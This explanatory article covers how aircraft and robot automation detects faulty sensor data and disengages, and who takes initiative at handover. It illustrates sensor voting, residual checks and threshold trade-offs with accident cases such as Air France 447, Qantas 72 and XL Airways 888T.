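# Automation that disengages on faulty data, and who takes the initiative when it does

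## Who has the initiative when a machine switches itself off?

Many automatic control systems check the measurements they depend on, and some switch themselves off when a check fails. Autopilots do this, as do some driver-assistance systems in cars and some devices that dose drugs. Self-diagnosis is a system's ability to detect that its own data, parts or competence are no longer good enough for the task. Disengagement is the end of automatic control, and either the system or a person can initiate it. When the system does, a person who was only supervising has to take control at a moment they did not choose.

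An airliner cruising on autopilot measures its airspeed with several independent sensors, and computers compare the readings. If ice blocks some of the sensors, the readings diverge. Once they differ by more than a set limit, the autopilot disconnects, a warning sounds, and the pilots have to fly by hand. The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 began this way. The passing of control from machine to person is called a handover, and the person's resumption of control is called a takeover, whether or not the machine prompted it. In this example the handover is instant, but the takeover takes longer because it isn't complete until one of the pilots has understood what happened and is flying the plane.

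If ice had instead blocked all the sensors in the same way, they would have agreed on a wrong speed, the comparison would have found no discrepancy, and the autopilot would have kept flying. This would have been a silent failure, a fault that the system does not detect or does not announce while it keeps acting.

### Authority: who can control what

Authority is the power to control a function to the exclusion of another agent at a given moment. The definition comes from research on robots and aircraft in Toulouse. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, treat it as a relation between two agents and a resource, such as a steering wheel or an aircraft's control surfaces. One agent has authority over the resource if it can control the resource at the other's expense. They distinguish three grades, from weak to strong:

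- *Access*: the agent may use the resource to reach a goal. An autopilot has access to the control surfaces as long as no pilot wants them.
- *Pre-emptability*: the agent may take the resource from the other whenever it needs to. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot in the middle of a climb uses this power.
- *Control guarantee*: once the agent has the resource, the other cannot take it back. A test drone might carry a switch that cuts the software out for as long as the safety pilot likes.

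Whatever authority one side gains, the other loses. If both have only access, each must wait until the other releases control, which Tessier and Dehais call cooperation. If both have pre-emptability, each can take control back from the other indefinitely. They call this competition and regard it as inefficient or even dangerous.

All three grades describe ways of taking or keeping a resource. A machine that disengages releases the controls, and the release alone does not give anyone else control. Tessier and Dehais allow for this in their list of unexpected changes of authority, which includes the operator taking over from the machine, the machine taking over from the operator, and a state in which no agent has authority any longer. *Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) gives an example of that last state, in which the autopilot has disconnected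 itself and the crew, who are not flying, do not know it.

### Initiative: who can start the change

Authority describes who controls what at a given moment, and initiative is the power to decide that control will change hands, and when. Older work on automation included little about initiative. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale sorted robotic systems into ten levels of automation, and many other scales followed, but Tessier and Dehais object that such scales lack rules for switching between levels.

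Tessier and Dehais report three modes from the literature, which differ in who can change the machine's level of autonomy. In *adaptive autonomy* only the machine can, as when a robot asks the operator for help with a problem it cannot solve. The machine can react quickly, but the operator cannot step in at will, even when the machine seems to be behaving wrongly. In *adjustable autonomy* only the human can make the change, as when an operator sets a drone to manual before it enters a narrow passage. The drawback is that the operator may react too late or wrongly. In *mixed initiative* either side can start the change. *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2008) cites a simulated space-assembly task that was run in two versions, one in which only the robot could request support and one in which the operator could also intervene at any time.

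The term "adaptive" has no settled meaning. *Flip-Team* (2026), a game-theoretic study of takeovers, applies it to systems that shift control according to human performance, trust or safety thresholds. This definition specifies what triggers a shift but not who may initiate it.

Under the Toulouse definitions, an airliner's autopilot is a mixed-initiative system, but the two sides have unequal powers. The pilots can connect and disconnect the autopilot, which can disconnect itself but does not ordinarily reconnect itself. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) proposes a formal scheme with a different imbalance. The human can override the machine without its agreement, but control returns to the machine only if both agree. The model compares the expected future cost of leaving the machine in control with that of human control. The human steps in once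 the advantage of human control passes a threshold of the form H/p, where p is that person's propensity to intervene. With H unchanged, a person half as ready to intervene lets the advantage grow twice as large before acting. This is realistic about tired or trusting supervisors, but p would be hard to estimate for a crew some hours into a night flight. The consent rule is more useful for the present question because it protects the machine's side from receiving control unprepared. Pilots have no such protection when an autopilot disconnects itself.

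The word "initiative" can also mislead, because in ordinary speech it means both choosing the moment and having to make the next move. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot by hand does both, and has probably looked at the instruments and taken hold of the controls beforehand. When the autopilot disconnects itself, it chooses the moment, but the pilot has to make the next move. From here on, "initiative" means only the choice of moment.

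To say that the machine "chooses" to disengage is a kind of shorthand. Engineers made that choice long before the flight, for a whole class of situations, when they fixed the limit at which airspeed readings count as disagreeing. They could not know what the crew would be doing when the limit was reached. Tessier and Dehais criticize the same gap in research on robots, where designers often treat the operator as an "infallible resort" and give the machine no model of the operator's condition.

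### Four cases

Whether the machine detects the fault is one matter, and whether any alert reaches the person is another. Crossing the two gives four cases.

| | An alert reaches the person | No alert reaches the person |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine detects the fault** | Announced disengagement. The machine has the initiative; the person must act next and knows it. | The machine has the initiative. If it lets go, nobody is in control and nobody knows it. If it carries on, the failure is silent. |
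| **The machine does not detect the fault** | The alert comes from elsewhere. The person has the initiative and must also act next. | Silent failure. The person is entitled to take over but has no reason to, so in practice nobody has the initiative. |

The airliner with disagreeing sensors belongs in the top left cell. This is the case designers intend, and the difficulty is in the timing. In the bottom left cell, the machine's checks have passed bad data, but a standby instrument, a colleague or the feel of the aircraft reveals the fault. The person then has to decide whether to believe the automation or the other evidence while the automation is still acting. Some levels of driving automation put the driver in this position by design.

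At the bottom right, the formal rules of authority are misleading. The pilot has pre-emptability throughout and could disconnect the autopilot at any second, but that power has no effect until somebody sees a reason to use it, and the only component built to supply the reason has detected no fault.

The outcome in the top right cell is the strangest, because the machine's self-diagnosis has worked and the result may still be worse than if it had kept flying. An aircraft in steady cruise may stay roughly on course for a while, which makes it harder to notice that no one is flying it.

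All four cases assume a real fault. A machine may also disengage when its data were good enough to continue, and the person still has to take over after such a false alarm.

### How a change of control goes unnoticed

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *What the heck is it doing?*, give a general account of the top right cell. They model human and machine as two agents acting on one device, using Petri nets, which are diagrams of states and the events that connect them. If one agent changes the state through an event that the other cannot see (a "hidden transition"), the two then have different information about the device. The uninformed agent waits for a step that can no longer occur, and its part of the diagram is deadlocked.

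One of their examples arose by accident in July 2011, during a test of a drone belonging to Onera, the French aerospace laboratory. The drone was flying itself to its first waypoint when rain began, and the safety pilot took over to land it. On the way down he happened to fly over the waypoint. The software registered the waypoint as reached and moved on to the second leg of the mission, but the operators' procedure did not advance while the drone was under manual control. When the rain stopped, the pilot gave control back and the drone set off for the second waypoint. The people on the ground expected it to head for the first. Nothing had broken, but they took its behaviour for a malfunction and began to panic. About a dozen team members were present besides the pilots, and none of them interpreted the behaviour correctly.

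Pizziol and colleagues see two ways to remove a hidden transition. Either both agents share the decision, or the agent that makes the change informs the other. Sharing the decision suits a drone between waypoints, but it works much less well for an autopilot with bad airspeed data, which would have to keep flying on data that had already failed its checks until a pilot consented. The remaining option is to inform the pilot, but Pizziol and colleagues point out that a person may miss or misread the message.

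An experiment that Mercier and colleagues published in 2010 illustrates how unclear it can be who has the initiative. Fourteen people each supervised a ground robot from a distance and took manual control to identify a target. While they were doing this, the experimenters simulated a failing battery, and the robot started back to base by itself. The interface showed the change in three places: the battery icon went from green to orange, the mode display blinked twice and changed from "manual" to "supervised", and a green message announced the return to base. Ten of the fourteen kept trying to identify the target.

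An eye-tracker recorded where the participants looked. Of the ten who did not understand why the robot no longer obeyed, only three had looked at none of the signals, and the other seven had looked at one or two. All four who did understand had looked at the battery icon and at least one other signal, and they needed between 6 and 35 seconds. With so few participants, this only hints that learning of a change without learning its cause may not be enough. Tessier and Dehais, describing the same set-up in 2012, report that nine of thirteen participants missed the change. They attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which people focus so narrowly on one task that they miss even alarms.

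They then tried a stronger alert on eleven people. The interface replaced the video image the operator was concentrating on with a four-second message that the battery had failed and the robot was returning. Nine of the eleven immediately let the robot go. The other two said they had understood but thought there was time to finish. The new alert was harder to miss and also explained the cause in words, so the result does not show which change made the difference. In both experiments, the robot took control away from a person who was using it. An autopilot that disengages leaves control to a person who was not using it, so the numbers do not apply to that case. The experiments do suggest caution in reading the table above, because a person does not belong in the left-hand column until they have taken in the signal on the display.

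### What the French research-ethics commission recommended

These ideas entered research ethics through CERNA, a commission set up by the alliance of French research bodies in digital science. Tessier was a member of the commission, whose *Éthique de la recherche en robotique* (2014) contains two recommendations that bear directly on initiative. The first, AUT-1, on taking back control, says researchers must consider what control the operator or user can take from the robot, what control the robot can take from the human, and which circumstances permit or require either. They must also study whether the human should be able to disengage the robot's autonomous functions. In the accompanying text, CERNA also asks whether a machine may keep control from an operator impaired by stress or workload, and on what objective grounds.

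Under recommendation AUT-2, researchers must ensure that the robot makes no decisions without the operator's knowledge, so that the operator never believes the robot is in one state when it is in another. Grinbaum, Chatila, Tessier and colleagues (2017) call this "imperative" in an English summary. They note that the recommendations address only researchers and engineers who are preparing, designing or carrying out a project. The recommendations therefore do not cover airlines, regulators or operators.

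Strictly speaking, an autopilot is not a robot under CERNA's glossary, because it cannot decide to change the aircraft's route or destination. The reasoning about robots still applies, since an autopilot can change its own state without the pilot's consent, which is why Pizziol and colleagues count it as an agent. AUT-1 fits imperfectly because it concerns each side taking control from the other, and a machine that switches itself off does not take control from anyone. AUT-2 does cover a crew who think the autopilot is flying when it has disconnected. Another recommendation, AUT-6, is that researchers analyse every state that human and robot can reach together, including states that follow from a failure of either. A thorough analysis should identify the state in which nobody is in control.

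*Avis Vehicule Autonome avril 2021* (2021), a later opinion by the French digital-ethics committee CNPEN, recommends that a remote operator be able to take back control of supervised public or shared automated vehicles at any time. This gives the operator the initiative, but the operator needs some sign of trouble to use it. If the vehicle's own checks have missed the fault, that sign has to come from somewhere else.

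## How does a machine find out that its own data are wrong?

A computer that reads a speed sensor cannot check the reading against the true speed. It can only compare it with other information, such as the sensor's own status report, what the aircraft can physically do, a second sensor, or a calculation from other measurements. Each comparison catches only some faults, and a fault that none of them catches becomes a silent failure.

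### Checks on a single sensor

The simplest way for a machine to detect wrong data is to read a status label sent with them. The units that supply an airliner's air data label their values with a status such as "normal operation", "no computed data" or "failure warning", and a receiving computer can ignore anything marked as a failure. Each unit sets the status by running built-in tests on its own electronics, so it can label wrong values as normal if the tests miss a fault.

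*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, describes how wrong data were marked as valid on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth in October 2008. The aircraft had three air data inertial reference units, which combine measurements of the surrounding air with those from gyroscopes and accelerometers. In cruise, one unit began to send intermittent spikes of wrong values. It flagged its inertial data as invalid but sent its air data, including the spikes, as valid. Many of the spikes arose when the unit's processor combined the value of one quantity with the label of another. The built-in tests covered almost every problem the unit could have, but the designers had not written one for this fault, which has occurred three times in more than 128 million hours of operation.

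The next check tests whether the data are physically possible. A range limit rejects a value that cannot be true, and a rate limit rejects (or slows) a change faster than the aircraft could make. An airliner cannot slow from 275 to 60 knots within a second, so a rate limit catches a sensor that suddenly blocks. It misses a sensor that blocks gradually, and one that sticks in steady cruise, because the stuck value is plausible and doesn't change. Some methods monitor the frequency content of a signal, which could in principle reveal a sensor whose output varies too little.

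### Two sensors show a disagreement, three allow a vote

Suppose one airspeed sensor reads 275 knots and another reads 60. The true speed may be 275 knots, with the second sensor blocked, or 60, with the first sensor faulty. The difference is 215 knots in both cases, so a computer that has only the difference can conclude that at least one reading is wrong. It can warn the pilot or disengage, but it has no basis for choosing a reading to continue with. Garmin's *GI 275 Pilot's Guide*, the manual for a small electronic flight instrument, lists a mismatch between sensors among the causes of automatic autopilot disengagement.

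Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault but can't locate it, so detecting a fault and identifying the faulty part are separate tasks. Durand, Godary-Dejean and colleagues (2009) make this distinction for mobile robots in *Inconsistencies Evaluation Mechanisms for an Hybrid Control Architecture with Adaptive Autonomy*. In their design, a robot that cannot resolve an inconsistency sends its human supervisor a description that includes the type of fault, its location and how critical it is.

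Airbus pilots can face the same gap. If the computers have already rejected one of the three air data sources and the remaining two disagree, the crew get an amber message that the air data disagree and have to work out for themselves what is wrong, according to an investigation report quoted on Aviation Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. In a separate investigation of an A320, the ATSB found that this message and its procedure could lead a crew to suspect the angle of attack data when the airspeed data were wrong. That crew dismissed a real stall warning as spurious during the approach.

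A third sensor makes a vote possible. Take readings of 275, 272 and 60 knots from sensors A, B and C, and let the computer treat two readings as agreeing if they differ by no more than 20 knots (an illustrative tolerance). The three differences are:

- A and B: 3 knots
- A and C: 215 knots
- B and C: 212 knots

Only A and B agree, so the computer rejects C and continues with their average, 273.5 knots. The pilots do not have to do anything. Many designs instead take the middle value, here 272 knots, which gives much the same result without explicitly rejecting C.

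Now let the aircraft fly at the same speed while ice blocks B and C in the same way. The readings become 275, 63 and 60 knots, and the differences are:

- A and B: 212 knots
- A and C: 215 knots
- B and C: 3 knots

Only B and C agree, so the computer rejects A, the one correct reading, and passes on 61.5 knots as a checked speed. Taking the middle value fails too, because the middle value is now 63. The rule has worked as written, but it gives a correct result only if the majority is right. With A and B alone, the computer would at least have detected a disagreement.

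The same thing happens if the computer compares each reading with the average of all three. If two sensors read *a* and the third reads *b*, the average is (2*a* + *b*)/3. The odd reading differs from the average by two thirds of the gap between *a* and *b*, and the matching readings differ from it by one third. As the gap grows, the odd reading always crosses the limit first, even if it is correct.

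### When the backups fail together

Voting relies on sensors failing independently. Suppose each sensor fails on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, a given pair fails on the same flight once in 100 million flights. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the neighbouring sensor, the pair fails together about once in a million flights, a hundred times as often, although neither sensor has become less reliable. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Air data sensors are prone to it because they sit outside the aircraft in the same weather, and the same people wash, paint and maintain them.

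A common cause does not always produce matching errors. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, the probable icing on Air France 447 left the measured speeds inconsistent, so comparing them revealed the fault. Matching errors are more dangerous. The ATSB reports that when Airbus developed the A330 and A340, it recognised that two angle-of-attack values wrong by a similar amount would make the computers reject the correct one. Airbus judged a simultaneous failure of two sources "extremely improbable", the rarest category in the certification rules.

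The angle of attack is the angle at which the oncoming air meets the aircraft. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Airbus flight-control computers therefore push the nose down when the measured angle gets too close to the stalling angle. This protection depends on correct measurements.

In November 2014, an Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about 4.5 degrees, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) of the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau. This did no harm at first. But the angle at which the aircraft's angle-of-attack protection activates falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and when it had dropped to 4.2 degrees, the frozen readings were above it. The co-pilot had noticed something odd about the displayed speed limits and disengaged the autopilot.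 The protection immediately became active and pushed the nose down. Although he pulled back on the stick, the aircraft reached a descent rate of 4,000 feet per minute.

About a minute after he disengaged the autopilot, the computers rejected the third air data source because its angle differed too much from the other two. Only the third sensor was still working. By then the captain had taken over and was levelling the aircraft about 4,000 feet lower, and he had to keep pulling on the stick to hold it there.

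The technicians and crew at first made the same mistake as the vote. The aircraft's fault display named sensor 3, and technicians on the ground suggested that the crew read out the three angles and, if necessary, switch off source 3. The crew did so, and nothing changed. About twenty minutes after that suggestion, the technicians reviewed the values and wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be the frozen ones. The crew then switched off source 2, which left the computers with too few sources to run the protection, and the controls behaved normally again, 55 minutes after the descent began. The manufacturer examined all three sensors and found no contamination, damage or defect that explained the blockage.

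As an interim remedy, Airbus told pilots to switch off two of the three sources so that the protection disengages, which this crew had arrived at by trial. The US Department of Transportation later published a rule requiring operators to replace certain sensors. Neither measure improves the vote's ability to detect two matching errors.

### XL Airways Germany flight 888T

Six years earlier, a similar blockage had killed seven people. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan in southern France for a systems check before XL Airways Germany, which had leased it, returned it to Air New Zealand. The BEA's accident report is *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010). *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016), written for pilots, reproduces the report's narrative and findings at length.

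Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the freshly painted aircraft without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into at least two of them. It froze during the cruise, and within about two minutes both sensors stopped moving, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Those values were correct for cruise, so there was not yet an error to detect. When the readings later became badly wrong, the monitoring still gave no warning because the two sensors agreed.

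The sensors sat on opposite sides of the fuselage. This separation protects against a bird strike or a local fault, but not against someone hosing down both sides of the aircraft. David and Sartorius (2011), two BEA investigators, add in *Hands across the sea* that the sensors could be mounted differently in waterproofing tests than on the aircraft. They call this a safety loophole, though they do not count it as a cause of the accident.

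One of the planned checks was to slow the aircraft until the stall protection activated. The Airbus manual from which Air New Zealand had taken the programme places this check at 14,000 feet. After air traffic control refused some of their manoeuvres, the crew improvised and began it at about 4,000 feet. They also skipped calling out the speeds at which the protection should activate. The captain let the speed fall and waited for the protection to activate.

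The frozen sensors had disabled the protection and corrupted the display that might have revealed this. The computers normally use the angle of attack to calculate the lowest safe speed, which they mark on the pilots' speed scale. With the measured angle stuck, the marked speed became proportional to the current speed. It fell as the aircraft slowed, so the aircraft's speed could never drop to it.

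The third sensor was working, and at 99 knots it triggered the stall warning. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down, as he had learned to do. But during the slow deceleration the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to its full nose-up position. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the report, the aircraft then rolled and pitched so unevenly that its airspeed readings diverged, and the flight-control system treated this as a failure of all three air data computers. It switched to its most basic mode, in which the automatic trim no longer works. A message to trim by hand was displayed, but neither pilot did so. The recordings stopped 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

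The machine's self-diagnosis went wrong twice on one flight. It missed a fault for more than half an hour because two faulty readings agreed. Then, in the middle of a stall, it wrongly diagnosed three computers as failed because other readings disagreed, and it handed control of the trim to a crew who didn't understand what the aircraft was doing. The BEA treated the improvised test as central to the accident, and a crew following the manual would have had about 10,000 more feet in which to recover. Even so, the safety function the pilots were testing had not worked since the cruise, and the system meant to warn them had not detected the fault.

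### Comparing a reading with a prediction

The one clue on board had come from the aircraft's two calculations of its own weight. The flight management system subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight, while another computer derived the weight from the angle of attack. With the angle-of-attack reading frozen, the two results drifted apart, and the message "CHECK GW" (check gross weight) appeared on a small display between the pilots. They did not notice it, and even if they had, they would have needed some thought to connect a message about weight with a frozen sensor.

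This was in effect a more advanced kind of check, in which the computer uses a model and other measurements to predict what a sensor should read. The difference is called the residual:

*r* = measured value − predicted value

If the size of the residual *r* exceeds a threshold *T*, the computer reports a fault. The prediction serves as another sensor, but a hose or an ice cloud is less likely to affect it, so the computer can detect a fault even when all the real sensors are wrong together.

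For the angle of attack, one prediction comes from the physics of lift. In steady flight the wings must carry the aircraft's weight. The lift they produce depends on the pressure of the oncoming air and, in a roughly linear way, on the angle of attack. Leaving out several smaller terms, this gives

*n m g* = *q S* (*C*₀ + *C*₁ *α*)

where *m* is the aircraft's mass, *g* is gravity, *n* is the load factor measured by accelerometers (1 in level flight), *q* is the pressure due to the aircraft's motion, *S* is the wing area and *α* is the angle of attack. *C*₀ and *C*₁ are constants that engineers estimate from test flights. Solved for *α*, the equation predicts what the sensor should read. Solved for *m*, it gives a weight that can be compared with the fuel records, which is the logic behind the message on 888T.

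Raab and Fezans (2024), in *Measuring the Angle of Attack*, tested three such residuals on recorded flights of an Airbus A320 that belongs to DLR, the German aerospace centre. One uses the lift model, in a fuller version of the equation above. Another derives the angle from the aircraft's motion relative to the ground, as measured by the inertial system. The last compares how fast the measured angle changes with how fast the equations of motion imply it should change. All the sensors were healthy, so an ideal residual would have stayed at zero. The flights produced these values:

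| Manoeuvre, with no fault present | Inertial residual | Lift-model residual | Rate residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp elevator movements | between +0.5° and −1° | about 0.3°, with a peak of 1.2° | nearly ±1° per second |
| Turn in a 42-knot wind | almost −2° | near zero | −0.08° to +0.15° per second |
| Slow deceleration to the stall protection | around zero | rising to almost 2° | up to ±0.3° per second |

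The inertial residual fails in the turn because the inertial system measures motion over the ground, whereas the sensor measures motion through the air. The turn was an ordinary manoeuvre, with a steady wind and a bank angle of only 20 degrees, but a threshold of 1.5 degrees would have produced a false alarm. The lift model fails near the stall, where a correct angle of attack matters most, because lift there no longer rises in a straight line with the angle.

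With a threshold of 3 degrees on either angle, the alarm would not have gone off in any of the three manoeuvres but might still have caught a fault like the one on 888T. In the slow deceleration, the true angle reached about 17.5 degrees, so a sensor frozen at 4 degrees would have read more than 13 degrees too low. In cruise, however, its residual would have been close to zero, so the alarm could only have gone off once the aircraft slowed down.

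The rate residual looks like the best of the three in the turn and near the stall, and Raab and Fezans suggest it may be useful for detecting faults, but they tested it without any. During the deceleration, the angle rose by about 8.5 degrees in 85 seconds, or 0.1 degrees per second. A frozen sensor would therefore have shifted the residual by only about 0.1, well inside the ±0.3 fluctuation that occurred with healthy sensors. Checking each moment separately would miss the fault that destroyed the A320 at Perpignan, though adding up the small discrepancies over a minute might reveal it.

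Predictions also depend on other data, which can be wrong. The lift model needs the air pressure from the speed probes, so if those ice up, the prediction goes wrong and a healthy angle-of-attack sensor looks faulty. The inertial method needs an estimate of the wind. A residual shows that the measurement and prediction differ but not which is wrong, as when two sensors disagree. Several residuals that use different inputs can help locate the fault.

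### Filtering out brief errors: Qantas flight 72

Designers can reduce false alarms without raising the threshold by making the computer wait to see whether a violation persists. Suppose the computer checks once a second, and a random disturbance pushes a healthy reading over the limit in one check out of 10,000. It will raise a false alarm about every three hours. If it waits for two violations in a row, and the disturbances are independent, the interval grows to about 28,000 hours. The gain is smaller in practice because a gust or a turn lasts longer than one check. While it waits, the computer still has to use some value for the suspect quantity.

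On the A330, the flight-control computers normally used the average of angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2. If either of them deviated strongly from the other two, the computers stopped using current values and held the last good one for 1.2 seconds. If the deviation lasted longer than one second, they rejected that source for the rest of the flight. This let a brief glitch pass without costing the aircraft a sensor, and the ATSB describes the method as generally very effective. It had one gap, which two spikes from the same unit could pass through if they came 1.2 seconds apart. On Qantas 72 that happened as follows:

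1. A first spike from unit 1 started the holding period. The computers used the stored angle of 2.3 degrees.
2. After 1.2 seconds they took the next values from both sensors and assumed that they were valid.
3. A second spike was present at that instant. Sensor 1 gave 50.6 degrees and sensor 2 gave 2.3, so the average was about 26 degrees.
4. A range limit applied to the result, but it ran from −10 to +30 degrees. Averaging with a good reading had brought an impossible value back inside it.
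5. At 26 degrees the aircraft would have been deep in a stall. The computers moved the elevators by 10 degrees to push the nose down. The stall protection supplied 4 degrees of this, and a correction for a nose-up tendency at high speed supplied the other 6.

Simulations by Airbus reproduced the recorded elevator movement if the second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds beyond the holding period, which is too short for the one-second rule to reject the source. A rate limit then made things slightly worse. It did not apply to the first value after the holding period, so the angle jumped to 26 degrees at once, but it slowed the return to the correct value. The corrections stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's stick had no effect on pitch.

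The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 feet before the captain regained control. The movement threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment. A second, milder plunge followed less than three minutes later.

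The autopilot had disengaged two minutes before the first plunge, within two seconds of the first bad data. The captain then flew by hand, except for 15 seconds when the crew tried the other autopilot. But on this aircraft the stick sends inputs to the flight-control computers, and those computers were still using the data from unit 1. Disengaging the autopilot had therefore left in place another layer of automatic control that could override him.

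The self-checks inside the flight-control computers identified the wrong part as faulty. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel that calculate the elevator position separately. Both used the same faulty angle but sampled it at slightly different moments, so their results briefly differed. The monitoring channel reported a fault in the computer, which was working as designed, and another computer took over with the same algorithm and the same data. Meanwhile, the crew received more messages than they could work through, along with false stall and overspeed warnings.

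Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations in the early 1990s had all missed the gap. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on these aircraft. It classified the event as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic", and its frequency was within the limit that the certification rules set for that category. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm.

### Why a stricter threshold can make things worse

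Airbus could have closed the gap by rejecting a source at its first spike, but aircraft would then have lost healthy sources to momentary glitches, leaving crews to deal with the loss. Every threshold and waiting time trades missed faults against false alarms, so it is more useful to compare the harm each does than to try to eliminate one of them. Raab and Fezans write that false alarms near the stall "must be avoided at all costs", but taken literally this would mean switching the monitoring off, which they also reject.

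Faults occur at some rate *λ* per hour, and the machine detects a share *d* of them. A detected fault leads to an announced handover, with average harm *A*. An undetected one leads to a silent failure, with average harm *S*. The machine also raises false alarms at a rate *f* per hour, each causing a needless handover with average harm *N*. The expected harm per hour is then

*E* = *λ* [*d A* + (1 − *d*) *S*] + *f N*

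A stricter threshold raises *d*, which helps if an announced handover is less harmful than a silent failure. It also raises *f*, because more healthy readings cross the threshold.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. One fault occurs per 100,000 hours. On an arbitrary scale of harm, a silent failure counts as 100, an announced handover as 10 and a needless handover as 1. The machine sounds the alarm when two airspeed readings differ by more than the amount in the left-hand column. Rates and harms are per 100,000 hours.

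| Threshold | Share of faults detected | False alarms | Harm from faults | Harm from false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 knots | 70% | 0.1 | 37.0 | 0.1 | 37.1 |
| 20 knots | 90% | 1 | 19.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 knots | 97% | 10 | 12.7 | 10.0 | 22.7 |
| 5 knots | 99% | 100 | 10.9 | 100.0 | 110.9 |

Tightening the limit from 40 to 20 knots nearly halves the total harm. Tightening it further to 10 knots detects more faults but increases the total harm. At 5 knots, the machine detects almost every fault, but the total harm is three times what it is at 40 knots.

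The turning point follows from the formula. If a stricter threshold raises the detected share by Δ*d* and the false-alarm rate by Δ*f*, expected harm rises when

Δ*f* / (*λ* Δ*d*) > (*S* − *A*) / *N*

The left side is the number of extra false alarms for each extra fault detected. The right side, 90 in this example, is the number of needless handovers that would cancel out the benefit of detecting one fault. The step from 40 to 20 knots adds 4.5 false alarms per extra fault detected, so it is worthwhile. The step from 20 to 10 knots adds about 129, which is more than 90, so it is not worthwhile.

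The best threshold is looser when sensors are very reliable. If faults were a hundred times rarer and everything else stayed the same, 40 knots would be the best of the four settings, because almost every alarm at a stricter setting would be false.

The best threshold also depends on the people who take over. If training or better displays halved the harm of both kinds of handover, to 5 and 0.5, the best setting in the table would move from 20 to 10 knots. If handovers went badly, with harms of 80 and 10, it would move to 40 knots. Engineers can measure on test flights how much healthy sensors fluctuate, as Raab and Fezans did, but they cannot determine *A* and *N* from sensor data because those depend on what the crew are doing and how well they cope.

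The formula also assumes that a stricter threshold detects more faults, which is hardly true when the sensors being compared fail alike, as they did on 888T. The two frozen sensors differed by 0.4 degrees. Designers would have had to set the limit below that to trigger an alarm, and the alarm would then have indicated a small disagreement between two readings that were both about to become badly wrong. Only a check that used different information, like the one on the aircraft's weight, could raise *d* for such a fault.

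The benefit of detection can also be negative. If an announced handover does more harm than carrying on with the fault would have, *S* − *A* is negative, and every additional detection that ends in a handover makes matters worse. This could happen when the bad data last only a few seconds, the aircraft is in steady cruise, and the sudden handover startles the crew.

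## What happened when an airliner's autopilot rejected its own speed data?

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. The aircraft's self-diagnosis worked largely as designed. Within about two seconds of the first faulty speed reading, the autopilot disconnected and an alarm sounded. Four minutes and 23 seconds later, the aircraft hit the Atlantic and everyone on board died. The BEA reconstructed those minutes from the flight recorders, which a search team raised from the seabed 23 months after the accident.

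At about 2 a.m. UTC, the captain left the cockpit to rest while the aircraft cruised at 35,000 feet near a cluster of storm clouds. The flying pilot, in the right-hand seat, was a 32-year-old co-pilot with 807 hours on the A330 and its sister type. The monitoring pilot, in the left-hand seat, was 37 and had 4,479 hours on those types. The captain had not formally said which pilot was in charge while he was away. The pilots turned 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid the weather on their radar, and slowed slightly to Mach 0.8, or 80% of the speed of sound.

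### How the speed readings failed

An airliner's computers calculate its speed by comparing the air pressure inside a pitot probe, a forward-facing tube on the fuselage, with the pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three such probes, each with an electric heater. In some high clouds, ice crystals enter a probe faster than the heater can melt them. The pressure in the tube then falls towards that of the surrounding air, and the calculated speed drops sharply. The blockage usually clears by itself within a minute or two. The BEA considers ice crystals the likely cause of the faulty speed readings on flight 447.

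At 2:10:04, with the right-hand speed reading already falling, the left-hand reading dropped for less than a second. That left the autopilot without the two valid sources it needs, and it disconnected. The flight-control computers separately detected that their consensus speed had fallen by more than 30 knots in one second, and switched to a more basic mode called alternate law. Three seconds later the standby probe's reading also fell, and the autothrust, which sets engine power, disconnected too. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

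The ice also affected the altitude reading. The computers correct the measured air pressure by an amount that depends on speed, so a falsely low speed produced a falsely low altitude. The two main displays would have falsely shown a loss of about 300 feet and a brief descent. The BEA suggests that the flying pilot may have seen this and tried to return to his cruising level.

Engine power was also a problem. When the autothrust disconnects by itself, the engines stay at whatever power they had. Here it disconnected while still adjusting to a lower speed the crew had just chosen, which left the engines turning at 84% of their reference speed. Level flight needed 95%, so someone now had to increase the power by hand.

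### What alternate law takes away

Airbus uses the term "control law" for the rules its flight-control computers follow when responding to the stick. Under normal law, the computers limit pitch (how far the nose points up or down), bank, speed, the load on the structure and the angle of attack, so the aircraft will not stall even if a pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

On flight 447, the computers still limited the structural load but no longer protected against stalling. Moving the stick left or right now moved the control surfaces directly, so the pilot had to counter every gust himself. The aircraft still responded almost as before when he pitched it up or down, and the computers continued to trim its pitch automatically.

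That familiar response removed a physical cue of an approaching stall. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot who holds altitude while losing speed has to pull the stick harder and harder. An A330 in alternate law holds its flight path without that pull, so if engine power is too low for the path, the aircraft can slow down until it stalls without anyone touching the stick.

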